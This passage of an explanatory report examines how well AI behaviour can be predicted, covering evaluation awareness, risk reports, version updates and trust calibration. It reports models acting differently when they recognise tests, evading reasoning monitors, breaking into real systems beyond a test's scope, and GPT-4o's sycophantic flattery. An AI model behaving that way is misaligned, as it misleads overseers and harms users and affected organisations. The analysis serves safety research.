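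The method extrapolates far from a small sample, but it still depends on future prompts resembling those in the sample. Evaluators must also specify a behaviour beforehand to measure its probability. A developer could have used the method to estimate how often a model would praise Hitler, but only if they had thought to test for that.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves differently as a result, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour after release. Similarly, a speed camera's records are a poor guide to how fast people drive elsewhere if drivers slow down when they see the camera.

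Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them as tests, and would behave well in those whatever it does in real use. Only the other 100 are evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. In practice evaluators don't know which tests the model recognised, so they can't make this correction. If it recognised all of them, passing them puts no upper bound on the failure rate.

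Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it suspected a test. The researchers varied this awareness and found that its presence made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common. Some of the improvement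 might therefore disappear in real use.

The problem remains in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, describes the model and its tests. It reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Signs of recognition are an imperfect measure, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and its reasoning, like the explanations discussed earlier, may leave out what influenced it.

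### Real systems that a model took for a simulation

A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that an outside partner had built. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In such a simulation, breaking into a computer is the purpose of the exercise and harms nobody, so evaluators who see a model do it learn that it can, but not whether it would hold back if the target were real.

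A clean result can also mislead when evaluators miss failures, as happened in the search for these cases. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of records that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as serious. The upper bound of 3/*n* applies only to failures that evaluators notice, so if they notice only half, the bound doubles.

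In another incident the internet connection was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 per cent. This rate doesn't predict what ordinary users will see, because the institute tested the model without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its generally released models.

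Anthropic had some warning of this kind of behaviour. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Evaluators had correctly identified both faults, which Anthropic's earlier system cards described, but this did not show that they would lead to break-ins at particular organisations during a test. A more general precaution, such as checking that the test environment was cut off from the internet, would have prevented the four earlier incidents without anyone having to predict what the model would do.

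### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can make tests more representative, and harder for models to recognise, by taking them from real conversations. OpenAI described this approach in December 2025 in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes details that identify the user, and deletes the last answer. The new model writes its own answer, and an automatic grader checks it for undesirable behaviour such as deception. The share of answers with a given fault is used to forecast how common that fault will be after release. OpenAI found that models showed much less awareness of being tested in these conversations than in conventional tests.

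The method can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1, when handling ordinary requests, sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator and gave users the impression that it had searched for information. An error in training had rewarded the model for using the tool even when doing so achieved nothing useful.

Developers can check forecasts of this kind after each release, which gives evaluators more regular feedback than most other predictions about frontier models. If replayed conversations contain 20 deceptive answers in 100,000, and the company finds 30 in 100,000 after release, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. Repeating the comparison for each release would show how large the errors usually are, and so how much margin to leave.

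Replayed conversations still differ from future ones. Users wrote their messages in reply to the old model, and they may ask a better model for things they never asked the old one. Agents are harder to test this way than chatbots, because each step depends on how the previous step changed files and websites, and evaluators would have to simulate those changes. The 3/*n* bound also still applies when a fault is too rare to appear in the sample.

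### The developer's case and the outside reviews

No single test can rule out rare and severe behaviour, so developers combine several kinds of evidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

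Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument for the newer rating as a series of claims. The main ones are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and the expected harm is low if it appears only in certain contexts.
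4. If a model did behave badly, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

This argument is sensible because its conclusion doesn't depend on predicting everything a model will do. A misaligned model would also have to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe and get past the safeguards. For the third claim, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of the models.

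The strength of such a case depends on whether the pieces of evidence could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three checks would miss a misaligned model 30 per cent of the time. If the checks fail independently, all three will miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. If one cause defeats all of them, such as the model detecting that it is being tested, all three could miss it as much as 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges this danger, listing among the limitations of its case the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes, that models have stronger hidden abilities, and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they get larger.

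METR reviewed this part of the case in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk as of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

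The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters as much as their agreement. Evaluators who think a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe don't need to predict what it would choose to do, just as an overseer needn't predict whether an agent will delete a database it can't reach. Judging what a model is able to do is much easier than predicting its choices, though it still requires tests that the model can't deliberately fail. Evaluators also have to repeat the judgement for every more capable model, and it gives no assurance about a model that is strong enough to do serious harm.

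Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators do not yet have a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests.

There are already signs that limited capability may not remain a sufficient reason for confidence. METR had much greater access to private data for a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the risk that Anthropic's models would speed up AI research. In the review, published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold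 Anthropic had set as an early warning.

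## What happens to people's expectations when the model changes version

Evaluators and users both learn how one version of a model behaves. When the developer replaces it, some of what they learned stops being true, and they often can't tell which part. According to the argument's third premise, people can't learn to predict a system unless it stays the same. This problem is easy to overlook because a new version is usually better on average.

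### How a better model can make its users do worse

Suppose a user has 100 types of task. The old version of a model gets 80 of them right, and the user has learned which ones and relies on the model only for those. The new version gets 85 right, but these include only 70 of the old 80. If the user carries on as before, they will accept wrong answers on 10 types of task, up from none, and still do by hand 15 types that the new version gets right.

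The user does worse even if errors do no harm, because the model now gives 70 correct outputs instead of 80. If each accepted error loses 9 times what a correct output gains, the 10 accepted errors cancel out 90 correct outputs, and the user's net result falls from 80 to −20.

Backward compatibility is the share of cases the old version handled correctly that the new version also handles correctly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrowed the idea from software engineering, where a backward-compatible update still works with older programs. In this example the score is 70/80, or 0.875, which is hardly more than chance would give. If the new version's 85 successes fell at random among the 100 types of task, they would include 68 of the old 80 on average, for a score of 0.85.

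Bansal and colleagues used a game to test the effect of updates. Paid online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's label or have the game compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin tended to get wrong, such as blue squares.

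After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some players, it now failed on only part of the group it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and these players did better than people whose Marvin never changed. For others, it began to fail on objects it used to get right, and they did worse than if there had been no update.

The payments made new errors especially costly. A player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would expect to earn $2.40 from 75 objects at 80 per cent accuracy and $2.55 at 85 per cent. Accepting a single wrong label would cancel that 15-cent gain. A smaller penalty might have made the incompatible update harmless or even useful.

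Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues also trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved all of them, but their compatibility scores, which measure the share of formerly correct cases that a program still gets right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a program that predicted deaths in hospital.

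### Measured change in language models

The best-known evidence about deployed language models comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

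Some of this was a change in format rather than ability. In June, GPT-4 put extra formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When the researchers removed them, the June version passed 70 per cent of the tests, compared with 52 per cent for the March version.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on an early version of the paper, also criticised the mathematics test because all its numbers were prime. When the commentary tested 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". It concluded that neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime. The current version of the paper includes composite numbers, and the March model still scores 84 per cent. This may be compatible with the commentary's results, because the commentary used only composites with no factor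 below 30, whereas many ordinary composites are even or end in 5. The March model may have recognised the easy composites and called everything else prime.

But a change in format matters to anyone who has to predict the model. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June even though the code had improved. As the commentary points out, knowing that a model still has an ability is little comfort to users who need new prompts to get at it.

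Average scores can also hide changes. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Some of these changes were probably random, since Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 3 to 7 per cent of survey questions when they asked the same version twice.

More recent research avoids this problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, made each model always choose its most probable next fragment, so that its answers did not vary at random. They compared successive versions of small open models. These are their results for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which came out three months apart in 2024:

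| Test | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | Formerly correct answers that became wrong | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.2 | 4.2% | 0.958 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 19.6 | 6.1% | 0.939 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 6.1 | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 8.5 | 11.7% | 0.883 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 8.2 | 27.4% | 0.726 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 2.5 | 44.9% | 0.551 |

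On every test, the new version was more accurate overall but got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. The two lowest compatibility scores are less worrying because the old version got only about a third of those questions right, some of them probably by luck, so few users would have had reason to rely on it there. On school mathematics, where the old version was right about four-fifths of the time, the new one lost far fewer correct answers. Updates may therefore do the least damage on the tasks where people rely on a model most. But 4.2 per cent is still too many new errors for a user who needs to be 99 per cent confident.

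Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that could identify the new errors, such as low confidence in the new model or a large shift in its probabilities. No sign worked for every task and every update. The models they tested were far smaller than frontier models, and none used a separate reasoning phase before answering, so the rates for those may be quite different.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used a language model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 long conversations. In October 2025, they tested the GPT-5 chat model that OpenAI offers to programmers and compared the results with another project's from August. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as disagreeing. In October, helpful behaviour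 was far more common. Differences in how the two groups ran the tests could explain part of this, but GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which suggests that GPT-5 itself had changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also fail to predict the effects of their own updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

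For this update, OpenAI added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check, and that users tended to favour agreeable answers in their ratings.

The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured how much the model pleased people.

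OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

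An update like this can make a user's expectations wrong without producing any obvious mistakes. Suppose half of a user's plans are good, and the old version endorses 80 per cent of the good plans and 20 per cent of the bad ones. A plan it endorses then has an 80 per cent chance of being good. If the new version endorses 95 per cent of good plans and 80 per cent of bad ones, that chance falls to 54 per cent. The user still sees the same kind of praise, but an endorsed plan is now only slightly more likely to be good than one picked at random.

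### New versions every few months

GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. Whole models now change at a similar pace. *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (The Next Web, 4 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of OpenAI's range. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users within days, so people who compared their experiences in early September may have been using different models.

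OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond what they were authorised to do when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48 per cent of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. According to OpenAI, the new model also handled unsafe requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model's written reasoning was harder to monitor. A supervisor who used to catch problems by reading that reasoning would therefore need to rely more on other checks, even though the model misbehaved less in tests.

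OpenAI also revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after releasing the card on 3 September. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training the model. It added a warning, missing from the release-day version, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### What the remedies cost and achieve

We can compare the remedies using the example of the 100 types of task. As before, a correct output gains 1, an accepted error loses 9, and checking a task catches every error but reduces the gain by 0.1.

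| What the user does after the update | Correct outputs accepted | Errors accepted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps using the old version | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Relies on the new version for the same 80 tasks | 70 | 10 | −20 |
| Stops relying on the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learns to avoid five of the ten new failures | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Gives the new version every task and checks every output | 85 | 0 | 75 |
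| Learns exactly what the new version gets right | 85 | 0 | 85 |

Keeping a fixed version preserves what the user has learned about the model and, in this example, gives up a gain of only 5. But the user misses corrections, such as the apparent improvement in GPT-5 between August and October 2025. Developers have to pay to keep old models running, and in 2023 OpenAI kept its fixed versions available for only a few months.

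A model's behaviour may change even when its version name does not. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as a judge. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update, but a fault in the software around the model could also produce these zeros. Such software can also affect how a model behaves. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as it did in ChatGPT.

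A company can also run both versions and send some requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu did this with the 10 per cent of requests that seemed most likely to produce new errors. Of the three cases they report, accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. They chose which warning signs to use for picking the requests after seeing the results, so the method might do worse in practice.

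Advance notice takes little effort, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. Notice could help users know when to reconsider their trust, but they still wouldn't know where the new failures are. In the example, a user who responds by abandoning the model ends up with 0, which is better than −20 but much worse than 80. If an error lost less than 7, the user would do better to ignore the notice. Notice is most useful when it prompts people to check outputs for a while.

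Release notes that describe changes in behaviour can do more. Willison (2023), a software developer, complained that nobody could build dependable software on a model that changed every few months without documentation. In the example, notes that helped the user avoid half of the new failures would raise the result from −20 to 25. But developers can describe only the changes they have found, so OpenAI could not have warned users about sycophancy that it had not measured. Users also have to act on the notes. In Riley's experiment, people who knew about a fault in advance kept relying on the faulty automation.

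Developers could instead train new versions to make fewer new errors. Standard training penalises a program for every error. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty for errors on cases the old version had got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for new errors,

where λ sets how much compatibility matters. They found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that very high compatibility made the program less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to individual users, which improved this trade-off on average, though by very different amounts for different users.

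*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists other methods, including training the new model to imitate the old one and choosing between their answers case by case. All these methods are easiest to apply when each question has one correct answer. Developers have a harder time deciding which of an old model's essays or business plans a new version should preserve. A penalty also can't prevent a fault that the developer doesn't measure.

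Re-testing after each update can find new failures before they do harm. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that businesses control updates to a hosted model as they would updates to other software they depend on. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often two versions give different kinds of response to the same request, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. The comparison shows which requests to inspect, but it misses cases where both versions answer and only the new one is wrong.

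Testers also need to separate real changes from random ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this by first comparing a model with itself. Kaplan then trained two small models on harmful advice and found that the method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. The change affected only some kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it. One model's answers hardly changed when it reasoned first but changed steadily with reasoning off. A test with reasoning on may therefore falsely reassure people who turn it off to save time or money.

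Thorough re-testing takes many scored examples. A tester needs about 140 from each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent on one type of task. Covering all 80 types of task in the example takes more than 11,000 per version, though testing both versions on the same examples can reduce the number. Testing on this scale is feasible for a large company but not for an individual user.

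### Whether users relearn quickly enough

Players in Bansal and colleagues' game adjusted quickly to a new version of the AI. Their results dropped after the update, then levelled off again within 75 objects. But they learned the outcome of every decision at once, and the AI's failures followed a rule with no more than three features. Users of a language model often get feedback late or not at all, so they may take longer to adjust.

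Even fast learners may not recover what they lose. In the example, a user who keeps the old habits loses 100 in each round of 100 tasks compared with staying on the old version, and gains only 5 per round after learning the new version perfectly. One round of mistakes takes 20 rounds to make up. If the next update arrives before then, the user would have been better off without this one. If the user loses only 1 per error, making up the loss takes four rounds.

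Users will also run into the 10 new failures, but they may miss the 15 new successes because they have stopped giving the model those tasks. Milk-plant operators who switched to manual control had the same problem. A user who learns only from failures will rely on the new version for 70 types of task, fewer than before the update. More updates like this could reduce that number further, even as the model improves.

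The reply is stronger when an update is large and mostly compatible. Suppose the new version gets 98 types of task right, including 79 of the 80 that the old version got right. The user then loses 10 in each round until they relearn and gains 18 in each round after that, so one bad round hardly matters.

A field experiment could test how quickly people relearn. A company could keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a month while moving the rest to the new one. It would ask both groups how likely certain outputs were to be correct, then have experts check those outputs. The reply would be right for that product if users of the new version could soon tell good outputs from bad ones as well as users of the old version could, and had begun to use the new abilities. It would be wrong if this took longer than the time between releases. Companies already try out new versions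 on small groups of users, so they would mainly need to add the questions and the expert checks.

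## Which findings about automation carry over to learned systems

Updates make some of users' knowledge of a model outdated. But even a model that never changed would be harder to learn than the milk-plant pump, which did one job in two modes.

According to several reviews, findings from such machines may not apply unchanged to AI. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, note that much of the older research used structured tasks with fairly stable feedback. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, which covers thirty years of research. Early decision aids for doctors mostly followed fixed rules, such as warning when two prescribed drugs interact, while newer systems learn from data. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who seek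 emotional support from AI, found no agreed model of human trust that researchers could apply to generative AI.

*Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) raised a similar doubt before chatbots were common. It warned that Lee and Moray's milk-plant results might not hold for consumer products, which seldom need constant monitoring or put anyone's job or safety at risk. This objection applies more to chatbots than to coding agents. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform. The older experiments studied systems that act, such as pumps and autopilots, so they may be a better guide to supervising agents than much of the recent research on AI advice.

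### Five conditions and three systems

Operators found a machine easiest to predict when it had a fixed function and few modes, when they could repeat the same task and see the outcome, and when its documentation was accurate. The table applies these conditions to a chatbot, a coding agent and a medical classifier that examines one kind of scan for signs of one disease.

| Condition | Chatbot | Coding agent | Medical classifier |
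|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | No. It attempts almost any task, and its model changes every few months | Partly. It works in one field but on many kinds of task, and its model changes as often | Yes, while the hospital keeps one version and its patients stay similar |
| Few modes | No. Instructions, memory, tools and reasoning settings can all change its behaviour | No. Project files and permissions can change it too | Usually. A scan goes in and an estimate comes out |
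| Repetition | Weak. Many requests are unlike earlier ones | Moderate. Tasks in one project resemble each other | Strong. Doctors see many similar scans |
| Visible outcomes | Varies. Users can look up a fact but may never learn whether advice was good | Partly. Tests run within minutes, but some faults appear months later | Partly. Follow-up exposes false alarms quickly and missed cases late |
| Accurate documentation | Partly. Some developers publish the behaviour they intend | Partly, for the same reason | Possible. The developer can state the accuracy it measured and for which patients |

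A chatbot's lack of a fixed function matters because people carry expectations from one task to another. *Assistant or Actor?* cites an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, who found that users of a multi-purpose AI system revised their expectations only cautiously as they moved between tasks, so the first few tasks influenced them disproportionately. This is less of a problem with a pump, because its first few runs involve the same job as its later ones.

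The coding agent gives faster feedback than the other two, but the developers in METR's study did not learn whether AI was saving them time, even though they could quickly see whether code ran.

The medical classifier is the most like the pump, but doctors learn about its false alarms sooner than the cases it misses. Suppose it reads scans from 1,000 people, 20 of whom have cancer. It flags 16 of those 20, along with 50 healthy people. Follow-up tests soon show the doctor which of the 66 flagged patients have cancer. The four patients it missed go home, and their cancers may not be found for years. Until then, the doctor has seen 50 false alarms and no missed cancers, and may learn to doubt the classifier's warnings but trust its all-clears.

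Wong and colleagues report both too little and too much reliance on automation in medicine. Doctors override many medication warnings because so many are false alarms, and relying too much on computer-aided detection can make radiologists' readings worse. The review recommends that medical systems display risk scores, confidence intervals, the intended patients and the source of the data. Documentation can help more here than with a chatbot, because a doctor can check whether a patient resembles those the classifier was built for, but no developer could describe all the questions a chatbot is suited to.

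### Observed errors still reduce use

The finding that people use a machine less after seeing it make errors carries over to AI, though the effect on use can be small. Fike and colleagues examined six studies of AI advice in risky situations. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately included AI errors. Participants' trust fell modestly after the errors, while their reliance fell even less and remained too high.

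Anthis and colleagues' experiment with diagrams also supports this, since participants' bids for the AI tool fell by much less than its value did. The experiment may also help explain a disagreement about easy tasks. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that trust in an AI system drops quickly after errors, especially on tasks people consider easy. In the diagram experiment, whether errors were on easy or hard tasks affected people's ratings of AI but did not clearly affect their bids, so errors on easy tasks may change what people think of a system more than how much they use it.

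This gap between attitude and behaviour was reported as early as 1994. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a study from that year by Bauhs and Cooke, in which giving users information about an expert system (a program built from specialists' rules) improved their calibration but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. With AI, people can also follow advice they claim to distrust. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

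These results support keeping trust and reliance separate when studying AI. They provide less evidence about whether people's reliance matches what a system can do. None of the six studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed formally compared people's expectations with the system's actual performance over time.

### Modes that users can't see

Mode confusion carries over in a changed form. The A320 at Bangalore had a limited set of modes, and the crew could read the active one on a display. A language model's behaviour can depend on a reasoning setting, the tools it can use, what it has stored about the user, and its system prompt, the instructions that the developer supplies before the conversation starts. Users often can't see the system prompt, and because it can contain any text, nobody could list every mode it might create.

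Reasoning settings measurably affect how a model behaves. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models follow the company's rules for their behaviour. GPT-5 Instant, which answers without extended reasoning, complied on 82 per cent of 596 test prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking complied on 89 per cent. Someone who had learned what to expect from one would sometimes be wrong about the other, although both are called GPT-5.

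A change to the system prompt can have a much larger effect. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, cites an unauthorised change that led xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. Users could detect the change only through the comments. Chan suggests that developers publish their system prompts, and that they could eventually use signatures produced by the hardware to prove that the published prompt is the one in use.

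Hidden instructions can surprise users even when a model behaves correctly. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test prompts, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The model should write only one, because the developer's instruction takes priority. The user can't see that instruction and may conclude that the model can't count.

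All of this evidence is about how models respond to their settings, but it doesn't show how often people are mistaken about which settings are active or how much harm those mistakes do. To measure mode confusion directly, researchers would have to ask users which settings they believed were active and what they expected the model to do next.

### No single reliability figure

Researchers studying conventional automation could often summarize a machine's reliability in one figure, such as the share of faults it caught, and telling people that figure could change how they used the machine. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which participants used an aid for identifying friend and foe in combat. Participants who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not know.

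A general-purpose model has no clear counterpart to this figure, because its success rate depends on what people ask it to do. The model in the earlier example gets 97.5 per cent of routine tasks right and 60 per cent of unusual ones. It is therefore right 90 per cent of the time for a user whose work is four-fifths routine, but only about 79 per cent of the time for one whose work is evenly divided. Success rates can differ far more between tasks in real models, such as Claude Fable 5.

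Guo and Wolfe give a similar warning about their own results. They advise readers not to take the overall compliance scores too seriously, because the scores are not weighted by importance or by how people use the models. A classifier for one disease can still have a meaningful accuracy figure if its patients resemble those in the test. But this conclusion rests on how models perform, and people given one average figure for a chatbot might still use it sensibly, for example as a reason to check more. Mozannar and colleagues could not test this, because they gave the figure to everyone who worked with the AI.

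### Trusting a system because it responds

People who can't learn to predict a system may still be able to steer it. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that the goal should be to support a continuing process of trusting through what they call responsivity, rather than to maximise trust "or to even calibrate trust". The argument is notable because Lee's earlier review with See made calibration central to the field. Chiou and Lee argue that research on calibration treats the person as a supervisor of a finished machine, and neglects how people can influence automation and settle conflicts between its goals and theirs.

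*Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a later paper by Chiou and Jessica Lee, defines responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, within a particular set of goals. It proposes five working criteria:

- The machine has the resources for its task and gives timely notice when it lacks them.
- It anticipates its partner's needs and notices when the person has missed something.
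- It makes clear who is doing what.
- It monitors its surroundings, including changes in its own abilities.
- It puts the team's shared goals ahead of one person's goals when they conflict.

A responsive agent would reduce how much its supervisor has to predict. Suppose a careful supervisor would refuse 30 of an agent's next 1,000 actions, and the agent pauses before 60 of the 1,000, including 27 of those 30. The supervisor then has 60 decisions to make instead of 1,000 and can give each one more attention, though three bad actions still get through.

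However, somebody must still make the prediction, and in this example the agent has to judge which of its own actions are doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that models' internal probabilities could help. But the supervisor also has to predict how often the agent will fail to pause, which is another rare event.

Responsiveness can also conflict with the conditions for learning. A system that adapts to each user keeps changing, and GPT-4o became sycophantic by adapting to what users liked. The last of the five criteria addresses sycophancy in principle, because flattering a user about a bad plan doesn't serve the goal that the user and system share. Researchers can't yet say which systems meet the criteria. Chiou and Jessica Lee knew of no instrument for measuring responsivity and were still developing one with support from the US Department of Defense.

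### Trusting a system because of its purpose

An overseer who can't foresee a model's actions might still trust it because of its purpose, as the visitor in Yudkowsky's example trusts the friend driving to the airport. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether people see it as ethical and sincere. People need both kinds of trust, because a system can be capable but deceptive, or well-intentioned but unreliable.

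Developers now publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to Chan, no other companies had published documents of this kind.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the Spec is meant to make a model's behaviour easier to predict. Hard rules, such as those against helping to cause catastrophes, apply whatever a user or developer asks. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. A model may adjust its tone to the context, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if explicitly told to. A user who knows this can expect the style of an answer to vary more than its facts.

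The Spec also helps readers predict how the model will handle particular requests, without knowing exactly what it will write. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

But the Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. OpenAI gives several reasons why models depart from it. Training may not have caught up with the latest revision, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, which may include memory, custom instructions and monitoring.

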